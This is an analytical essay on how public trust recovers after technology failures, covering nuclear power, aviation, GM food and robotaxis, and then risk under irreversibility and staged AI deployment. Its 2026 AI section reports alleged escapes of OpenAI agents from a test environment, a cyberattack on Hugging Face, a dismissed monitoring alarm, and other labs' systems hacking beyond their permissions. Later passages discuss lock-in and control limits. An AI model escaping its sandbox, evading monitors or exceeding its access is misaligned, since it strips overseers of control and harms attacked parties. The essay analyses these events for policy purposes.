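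Other countries have changed course. Swedes voted in 1980 for a gradual phase-out of nuclear power, but Sweden never completed it and now plans new reactors. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but its owner now plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft. Public distrust of nuclear power is therefore not necessarily permanent, although dismantling a reactor is nearly irreversible.

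### Commercial aviation

Aviation has recovered from its disasters many times. The British Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Britain grounded the fleet, and investigators submerged a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal cracked. Other manufacturers used the findings on metal fatigue. A redesigned Comet returned in 1958, but Boeing and Douglas soon dominated the market with larger jets. Jet travel grew quickly. The disasters did lasting damage to the Comet's manufacturer, though its rivals' jets might have beaten it anyway.

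The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of failed certification. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

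The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX led regulators around the world to ground the plane. The FAA cleared it after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and airlines had agreed to retrain their pilots. European regulators insisted on their own review, and China took more than two years longer than the US to resume flights. Passengers returned to the MAX much faster than foreign regulators regained their confidence in the FAA.

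Besides investigation and repair, a lack of easy alternatives could also help explain the 737 MAX's return. Airbus makes the main alternative, but an airline that switched its order would have waited years for delivery. Airlines that flew only 737s would also have had to retrain their pilots and mechanics. Most passengers choose a flight by price and time and may not know which model they will board. If airlines and passengers had been able to avoid the MAX as easily as people can switch chatbots, its recovery might have been slower.

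In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, killing nobody. The FAA grounded similar planes for about three weeks, but it supervised Boeing more tightly for much longer, limiting production of the MAX and not allowing an increase until October 2025. Airlines kept flying the planes they had, so they and the regulator kept learning from them, whereas a utility that stops ordering reactors has no comparable source of evidence.

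### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food lost public support without an accident like those in nuclear power or aviation. In 1996, British supermarkets began selling a tomato purée labelled as genetically modified. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well for a time. The supermarkets had withdrawn it by 1999, although no shopper was known to have fallen ill from it.

Public distrust of GM food probably stemmed in part from an earlier failure over beef safety. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that British beef was safe, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle. When officials then said GM food was safe, people had a recent reason to doubt them. Environmental campaigns and newspaper coverage also contributed, as did the fact that the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers. According to IPS Journal, public trust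 in a technology depends on whether people think it is safe, useful to society and responsibly managed.

The same article cites a fall in the share of Americans who believed GM food was safe, from 37 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2020, although about 88 percent of scientists in one survey considered it safe. The fall may not be real, because the 2020 survey allowed people to answer that they didn't know enough to say, and about a third did. The share who called GM food unsafe also fell between the two surveys. Still, belief in its safety remained low long after Americans had begun eating it.

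Shoppers kept eating genetically modified (GM) food because farmers made most of the decisions. More than 90 percent of the corn and soybeans planted in the US are now genetically modified. Eating GM food without incident did little to build trust, because most packages did not mention GM ingredients and nobody can judge long-term safety by taste. The use of a product can therefore spread for decades without correcting pessimistic beliefs about it, if people do not know they are using it.

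In Europe, low trust in GM crops came with restrictions on them. The European Union approved no new GM crops from the late 1990s to 2004, and in 2015 it allowed member states to ban the cultivation of GM crops, even those EU regulators had found safe. More than half did so in all or part of their territory. Few European farmers had invested in GM seed, and conventional seed was readily available, so the bans cost them little. But European livestock farmers still buy large quantities of imported GM soy and would struggle to find enough conventional feed to replace it.

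### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's cars had driven about three million miles in self-driving mode. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at their rate the chance of a fatal crash in that distance would have been about 3 percent. One crash is little evidence, but the crash and the braking decision together gave people good reason to distrust Uber's cars.

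The crash also seems to have affected opinions of other companies' cars. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent that December. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share had risen again by the following spring. *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) put it at more than seven in ten a year after the crash. Uber's crash was not the only self-driving incident in the news in early 2018, so the surveys cannot isolate its effect.

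Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let other companies continue. Waymo, Google's sister company, began a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs that December. Uber resumed limited testing elsewhere and sold the programme in 2020. The crash was probably only part of the reason for the sale, because Uber was by then under pressure to reduce its losses.

The contrast between companies was sharper in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides there at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's staff did not tell regulators about the dragging. Lawyers hired by the company later found that staff had relied on a video to show it, and that connection problems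 had interrupted the video in some meetings.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. Waymo, which was operating in the same city under the same regulators, kept its permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so it might have closed the business eventually even without the collision.

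AAA's later surveys show no lasting jump in fear after Cruise's collision. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that the share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55 to 68 percent in the year to early 2023, months before the collision. By February 2025 it was 61 percent, and 13 percent would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year earlier, according to KQAK's *AAA*. Matthew Conde, a spokesman quoted in AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, suggested that fear might subside as people gained experience of the cars. The hot stove effect works against this, because the most frightened people are the least likely to ride.

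Robotaxi use has grown much faster than general trust in self-driving cars. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that September 2026 was Waymo's busiest month in California, with 1,528,823 driverless rides. Because a service needs only a small minority of people as customers, it can grow tenfold while most of the country is afraid of it.

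Waymo's own safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 180 such crashes over that distance and human drivers about 1,020.

Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and on 6 November another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department considered the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly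 entered construction zones. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

The department may well have been right despite Waymo's average safety record. Construction zones make up a tiny share of the 271 million miles, so a car could be very dangerous in them and still have an excellent overall record. Waymo had also had a chance to fix the problem. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how the company halted freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen incursions to federal regulators. Waymo later resumed the service.

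The effects went beyond California only for Waymo, which suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept carrying passengers on city streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected the company to suffer most on trips to airports. Nobody can yet tell whether customers will leave, since the record number of rides came before the ban.

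### AI agents in 2026

In the best-known AI failure of 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during testing in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to allegations described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

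The incident damaged OpenAI's claim that it could control its experiments, though the products its customers had used for years had not failed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. One alleged sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a search for vulnerabilities inside the test environment. OpenAI took this to be part of an evaluation and let the tests continue, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

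If that account is correct, the company had a working alarm and a plausible reason to dismiss it. More alarms would not have helped unless somebody had been willing to stop the tests to investigate one. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

California also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and disclosed only 27 of those cases. OpenAI itself reported the larger number to the state. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has confirmed that every case was an attack, and some may have been minor. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had made a broad and transparent effort to understand and correct the behaviour.

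The failures changed OpenAI's plans, at least for a while. On 25 September, five days after another agent had escaped during training, the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The state alleges that the pause lasted only five days. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its stock-market listing, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

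Outside scrutiny also increased. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined a group of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI. The company also began a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations access to its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding their behaviour. But Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. Apollo therefore has less freedom than air-accident investigators, who do not need an airline's permission to choose which crashes to study.

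Some of this pressure might have come without the attack on Hugging Face. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June, before the attack, but California's lawsuit is mainly about the attack.

Bonta, the California attorney general, said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic's own conduct may justify that scrutiny, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. In the same article, Pusateri objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That defence may help OpenAI in court, but it gives people who accept it more reason to distrust the whole industry.

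The large developers also signed a non-binding agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly. By late 2026 the incidents had led to investigations, a major lawsuit and voluntary commitments, but no new federal law. The incidents may have strengthened oversight, but it is too soon to say whether the extra scrutiny will last.

### Opinion polls and continued use

Polls taken after the attack show widespread concern about AI, but they are poor evidence that the attack caused it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so the 3-point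 rise could easily be chance.

August is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI had already acknowledged the attack in July. The September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but other events could have raised it. Earlier that month, a researcher had publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and AI companies had called for slower development. About 69 percent of respondents had followed news of those calls.

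The longest survey series, from Pew, shows that most of the rise in concern came by 2023. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, IPS Journal reports. It was 50 percent in 2025, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so concern grew as millions of people began using AI and hearing about it, without a single dramatic accident.

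Most US voters already wanted slower AI development in August 2023, when a poll reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* found that 72 percent favored it and 82 percent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of adults said a slowdown would be good. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean support fell, but the comparison provides no evidence that the incidents created that support.

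In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The interviews ran from 24 to 28 September, and OpenAI announced its pause on the second day. Researchers could in principle compare answers from before and after the announcement, but the single day of interviews before it probably produced too few responses. A larger poll that happened to be under way during an incident could separate the incident's effect from the longer trend.

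Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. In December 2025, before these incidents, 63 percent of US voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The share who used AI at least monthly had risen 6 points in six months, to 48 percent. The two shares total 111 percent, so at least 11 percent of voters were in both groups.

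OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That was nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the figure cannot show how users reacted to the attack. Even a current figure would be poor evidence of trust, since it could keep rising if more people joined than left.

People may also judge AI's effect on society separately from its usefulness to them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50 percent thought it was good for them personally. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can reasonably keep using it while worrying that its developer cannot control its experiments. The attack on Hugging Face was strong evidence about whether a developer can control its experiments, but weak evidence about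 whether its chatbot is useful. Doubts about developers' control are more likely to affect votes and regulation than the number of weekly users.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want AI development slowed but very few want it stopped, partly because they expect medical advances and think the US must compete with China. In this respect, American opinion in September 2026 was milder than Italian opinion after Chernobyl. But September was only two months after the attack, which is too soon to judge long-run trust.

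### Why some failures had lasting effects

| Failure | Immediate deaths | Withheld information | Main alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Early statements understated the damage | Coal and gas | Harder to finish US reactors; orders had already collapsed |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 | Soviet officials hid the accident at first | Other fuels, where available | Italy left nuclear power; France and Ukraine did not |
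| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Boeing left the software out of pilots' manuals | Airbus, after a long wait | Plane returned under tighter supervision |
| Uber, 2018 | One | Not the main issue | Other self-driving companies | Uber sold its programme; the technology spread |
| Cruise, 2023 | None; one serious injury | Staff did not mention the dragging | Waymo | General Motors ended the programme; Waymo grew |
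| OpenAI agents, 2026 | None | California alleges that OpenAI misled the public | Rivals with similar problems | Too early to know |

The number of deaths did not reliably predict what followed a failure. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and the plane returned to service, while Cruise lost its permits after a collision that killed nobody. GM food is not in the table because there was no single failure to list, yet European restrictions on it have lasted for more than twenty years. Severity still matters within an industry. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months after the two crashes, but only for about three weeks after the panel blew out.

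Withholding information can do more damage than the original failure, because it gives regulators a reason to doubt everything else a company tells them. This may explain why California suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits but barred Waymo only from freeways, though the comparison is imperfect because Cruise's car had seriously injured someone. Boeing shows that a company that withheld important information can still recover if others can inspect its product for themselves. Outside access to OpenAI's experimental models could help rebuild trust in the same way, provided the company does not choose what the evaluators see.

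Whether the damage from a failure stays with one firm depends largely on whether its customers can switch to a competitor. Cruise's passengers could switch to Waymo, and airlines could buy jets from the Comet's rivals. In both cases, the firm lost its market while the technology grew. Shoppers who distrusted GM food had no trusted GM brand to choose instead, so they avoided the whole category. Similarly, in Italy the alternative to a distrusted nuclear reactor was usually a different fuel. AI users can switch chatbots in minutes, which should concentrate the damage on the firm at fault, but less so if people think every developer has the same problem.

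Past investment can keep a technology in use long enough for it to recover from a failure. Airlines already owned hundreds of 737 MAX planes, and France had spent heavily on reactors, whereas European farmers had spent almost nothing on GM seed. Once the equipment or skill is gone, returning to the technology is harder because a country must pay for it again. Most individuals have little invested in a particular chatbot. A hospital that has rebuilt its routines around an AI system is more like an airline with a single type of plane, and is likely to keep the system after a failure even if it should replace it.

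Rules adopted after a failure can outlast the fear that prompted them. Several years after Three Mile Island, evacuation rules could still stop a finished reactor from operating, and Germany's last nuclear plants closed after most voters had changed their minds. Lasting rules can also be valuable. Strict air-safety rules help prevent crashes, and they stay in force through long periods without one, when passengers and politicians might otherwise see little reason to pay for them.

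A rule is less likely to outlive its purpose if it states what evidence would end it. Regulators ended the grounding of the MAX when they accepted Boeing's changes, and California will lift Waymo's freeway restriction once the company shows it has fixed the problem. Germany's phase-out had a closing date but no safety test that would let a reactor stay open, and EU countries can ban GM crops without showing that they are unsafe. Such conditions require someone other than the company to judge whether it has met them, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to resume the training it paused in September.

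## Losses that cannot be undone and the pace of early deployment

Most of the losses described so far were slow or expensive to reverse. Germany could build new reactors, and a hospital could retrain its doctors. Nobody can recover from a loss that cannot be undone, so a small risk of one has to be judged differently from a small risk of an ordinary error.

### Why averages mislead when a loss is final

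Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an irreversible loss. If that chance stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding the loss for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Over a long enough period, the loss is practically certain.

Suppose people learn to run the system more safely, so that the yearly chance of an irreversible loss is 1 percent in the first decade and halves each decade after that. The chance of a loss in the first decade is then 9.6 percent, and the chance that one ever happens is 18.2 percent, so about half of the total risk falls in the first decade. If the yearly chance stayed at 1 percent, the first decade would account for only 15 percent of the risk in the first century.

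The value of a careful start depends on which of these patterns is closer to the truth. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper about human extinction, shows that if risk stays constant, removing all of one period's risk adds only one period of value on average, because the later risks remain. Making the AI system's first decade perfectly safe would therefore add at most ten years of benefits, however long the system might otherwise run. If the risk halves every decade, this limit does not apply, and the gain over a thousand years would be about 87 years.

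The paper doubts that the risk of extinction will fall in this way. The risk from an AI system could fall as developers repair its faults, or rise as it becomes more capable and gains more permissions. Extra caution in the first weeks makes the most sense for faults that early use will expose and developers can fix.

When losses are final, the average across many systems also stops matching what happens to one system over time, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose 100 hospitals each run a system with a 1 percent yearly chance of failure. If every failure takes a year to repair, about one hospital is without its system at any time, and each hospital is without its system about 1 percent of the time. If failures are final, about one hospital still loses its system in the first year, but every hospital eventually loses its system for good. A company that owns all 100 hospitals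 can plan around the first-year figure, but a country with a single AI regulator cannot, because it has no other regulators to average over.

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) describes a gamble that shows how far the two averages can diverge even without a final loss. Each coin toss raises your wealth by 50 percent or cuts it by 40 percent, so the average result is a gain of 5 percent. After 100 tosses, a huge crowd of players would have, on average, about 131 times their starting wealth, because a few extremely lucky players would pull the average up. But a player with 50 heads and 50 tails would have 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of their starting wealth.

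An expected value can be a sound guide to a decision that risks an irreversible loss, provided the estimate of that loss includes everything it would rule out. Peters argues that economists have wrongly relied on averages over imaginary copies of a person, but he acknowledges that someone following a 1738 theory of utility would also refuse the coin toss, because the theory gives more weight to losses that leave a person poor.

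### A technology forgone, or oversight given up

Some fear that people will reject a useful technology for generations. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay AI whose benefits are better documented than its harms. He cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. Legal risk can therefore slow invention, though a drop in patents is much less severe than the disappearance of a technology.

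Few rejections of a technology are permanent, as the revival of nuclear power in several countries shows, but reversing one does not restore the benefits people missed in the meantime. If a diagnostic system would save 100 lives a year, a ten-year delay means 1,000 people die whom it would have saved, even if every hospital then adopts it.

Early adoption can also shut out better technologies. Gans points out that by the time a harm appears, one type of AI may be so far ahead that switching to a safer type is difficult or impossible. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did. He proposes public funding for types of AI that the market neglects.

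The other fear is that people will give up oversight of AI and be unable to get it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the economy, government and other systems to the point of existential catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives might be enough to cause this, even without a sudden leap in capabilities or an openly hostile AI.

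*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how this could happen inside an organisation as its procedures and staffing adapt to an AI system. Each step brings a visible saving, while the loss of control is spread out and hard to see. Going back becomes harder each year, even if the original decision was meant to be provisional.

Institutions can reverse course, as Belgium did over nuclear power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains why this may not hold for institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly any intellectual work people can. In the past, institutions changed partly because leaders aged and died, foreign powers intervened, or new technologies favoured new values. An institution run by AGI might avoid these pressures by storing its goals exactly, carrying them out reliably and preventing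 disruption.

This reply works only for AI far more capable and powerful than the systems most organisations use. It has little bearing on a hospital that has stopped checking an AI's diagnoses, where doctors still die and retire, and governments and competitors can force a change.

Holden Karnofsky, a blogger who takes lock-in seriously, called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 report partly fills that gap, but its claims about future institutions remain untested.

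*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. There is reason to doubt this, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and long supply chains, which need working institutions. If institutions decayed badly enough, AI progress might slow or stop. That could be a disaster in itself, but it would not be the steady slide into powerlessness that these scenarios predict.

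Definitions of lock-in also differ on how permanent the loss must be. One definition quoted in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some property of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Unlike an absorbing state, lock-in in this sense may be reversible.

Of the two losses, the rejection of a technology is better documented in history. Lost oversight would probably be harder to reverse, though, because a country without people who can judge an AI system's decisions may not notice the loss.

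### Safety as control over what cannot be reversed

Shu and Wei propose that AI safety should consist mainly of keeping irreversible decisions out of AI systems' hands. Part of their argument is about volume. If each of *N* actions has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss over a million actions is 63 percent. A system that takes 100,000 actions a day would reach a million in ten days. An error rate that looks negligible for one action may therefore be unacceptable for the whole system. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is questionable because copies of one model share its flaws and may all fail together. Developers may also lower the error rate as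 the number of actions grows. But people who judge an AI system by its record on single tasks can easily overlook how the risk accumulates.

The proposal sets three limits on AI systems. A system may not carry out irreversible decisions on its own authority. It may not directly control critical resources, such as weapons or large computing clusters. It may not expand its own powers faster than a set rate without outside approval. Shu and Wei define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, so the first limit also covers decisions that people could undo only at great expense.

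In their main theorem, they claim that under these limits an AI system always has less control than the most powerful human institution. They measure control by multiplying four quantities: how fast the system makes decisions, how much each one matters, how many places it reaches, and what share take effect without people having any real chance to reverse them.

As stated, the theorem does not follow. Suppose engineers keep adding computing power, so that an AI system makes a thousand more minor decisions each day than the day before. Each can be easily reversed, but half take effect without review. The system stays within all three limits, yet its measured control grows without bound. The proof avoids this problem by covering only the areas that the limits protect, where the limits already leave the AI little or no authority. The conclusion is then close to a restatement of the premise that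 only people may make irreversible decisions.

Shu and Wei's argument depends on assumptions that are open to question. People have to recognise an irreversible decision beforehand, keep the limits in force when competitors drop theirs, and do more than rubber-stamp what the AI proposes. Shu and Wei warn that efficiency pressure erodes limits in small steps that seem reasonable, and that a person who approves decisions under time pressure may have no real control. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated their model against real organisations.

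Gradual disempowerment is a particular problem for the proposal because thousands of small, reversible decisions can together cause an irreversible loss without any one of them meeting the proposal's threshold. A hospital that decides not to replace a retiring radiologist could reverse that decision by hiring another. After twenty such decisions across a region, there may be nobody left to train new radiologists.

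Despite these objections, it is often easier to put a dangerous action out of an AI system's reach than to prove that the system will never choose it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about finance, concluding that a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a commitment made in stages can lower the chance of an irreversible action, while monitoring cannot.

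That conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that the irreversible action takes no time and that its probability depends only on which actions the system can take, so a monitor has nothing to interrupt. In practice, a monitor might notice strange behaviour days earlier and suspend the system. But the assumption is realistic for a payment that goes through in a fraction of a second without warning, and delaying the payment gives the monitor time to act.

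### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have a way to calculate how much caution an irreversible decision deserves. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry analyzed decisions such as whether to build on natural land. Building permanently alters the land, while a planner who leaves it alone can still build later. If the planner will know more by then, leaving the land alone has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out.

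Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the calculation. A planner who learns before choosing can take the better action in each case. One who does not learn has to take whichever action is better on average. Option value is the difference:

option value = average of the best results − best of the average results

It is never negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

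Suppose an AI system is good with probability 0.8, in which case deploying it gains 10, and bad with probability 0.2, in which case deploying it causes a permanent loss of 30. A pilot would reveal which it is without lasting harm, but the delay would reduce the payoff by *c*.

| Choice | If the system is good | If the system is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Run a pilot, then deploy only if the system is good | 10 − *c* | −*c* | 8 − *c* |
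| Wait without learning anything, then deploy | 10 − *c* | −30 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

Deploying now has an expected gain of 2, but the pilot is better if the loss from delay, *c*, is less than 6, the expected loss the pilot avoids (0.2 × 30). If the pilot reveals nothing, the delay brings only a loss. Fisher stresses that without learning there is nothing to gain from postponing the decision. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, which is 6 here, from the net value of waiting, which is 6 − *c*.

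Real pilots fall between the two extremes. A pilot that detects only half of bad systems is worth 3 before the cost of delay. If it also wrongly rejects a fifth of good systems, and those systems are never reconsidered, it is worth only 1.4. A pilot's value also depends on the chance that the system is bad. At 1 percent, a perfect pilot is worth 0.3 before the cost of delay. Its value peaks at 7.5 when the chance is 25 percent, where deploying and rejecting the system look equally good.

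*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) offers another reason to run a pilot. It models a company that can deploy an AI system, pilot it, or wait for better models. In the model, a pilot builds the company's ability to use AI, for example by preparing data and training staff, but does not reveal whether the system is good. Piloting beats waiting only if the ability gained is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the irreversible loss in his model is the money spent on deployment, so his results concern wasted investment more than harm to the public.

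He also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment. Suppose a system that a company installs now could capture only 30 percent of future improvements without an expensive rebuild. If the company is more than 30 percent likely to find deployment worthwhile later, any speed-up in progress favours waiting over deploying, leaving aside what the company would learn from using the system.

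Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. Roughly, a sector should adopt it once the yearly gain exceeds

chance of disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × total loss from being stuck

Suppose a sector would gain 1 a year from adopting a technology, with a 2 percent chance of disaster, a 60 percent chance of being unable to stop using the technology, and a loss of 100 if both happen. The expected loss is 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. If better preparation cuts the chance of being stuck to 40 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.8 and the sector should adopt. Making adoption easier to reverse can therefore justify moving faster. Where regulators cannot set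 different taxes for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough may help.

### The case against waiting

In the original land problem, only building is irreversible, but delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent. A patient who dies while a hospital is running a pilot cannot benefit from a later rollout. If such losses bring the cost of delay to 7 in the example, the hospital should deploy now, even though one such decision in five will end in a permanent loss.

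Acemoglu and Lensman's model shows how easily a calculation can leave out people who die waiting for a technology. In the model, a technology that makes the economy grow faster should eventually spread more slowly, and adoption almost stops as the growth rate approaches the rate at which society discounts the future. Future output is then so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters, while the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology. This is reasonable if later gains can make up for earlier losses, but later gains cannot compensate people who died before the technology reached them.

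The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and compares it with learning from real use. As an example with made-up numbers in his two-period model, suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35 percent chance of also doing damage of 3. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Using the system then loses 0.05 per period on average (1 − 0.35 × 3), so without learning nobody should adopt it.

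If adoption is reversible, full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful. There is a 65 percent chance of keeping it and gaining 1 in the second period, so the expected total is

−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.535

If adoption can be reversed, society should adopt a system that it expects to do slightly more harm than good at first, because using the system is how it learns whether the system is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, full use gives an expected total of −0.095, since people are stuck with the system whatever they learn. Using it at about 46 percent of full scale, and expanding only if no harm appears, gives 0.09, so even a pessimist may do better with limited use than with none.

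That result assumes the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to use. It may rise more slowly if the harm takes years to appear, or if users have stopped checking. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many physical products, such as drugs, but doubts they can predict how people will change their behaviour. A test might show that AI makes students' homework easier to fake, yet miss the new ways of learning that develop around it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

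Caution can also become permanent by accident. The company in Tewari's analysis has to make a final choice at the second date, but a real company can always expect a better model next year, so it could postpone deployment each year indefinitely. A regulator can make the delay even harder to end by requiring evidence from wide use before it allows wide use. This imposes the hot stove effect by law, even on people who would have been willing to try again.

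### How to keep early deployment reversible

A staged release keeps some of the benefits of real use while limiting the damage from a failure. Fewer people form their first impression during the system's worst weeks, and developers can warn those people what to expect. Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault that matters. If a bad system fails once in 10,000 uses, a pilot of 1,000 uses has only a 9.5 percent chance of showing it. In the earlier example, that pilot would be worth about 0.6 before subtracting the losses from delay. With 30,000 uses, the chance of seeing the fault is 95 percent and the pilot is worth 5.7. A small pilot without failures can do harm if people take it as proof of safety and check less.

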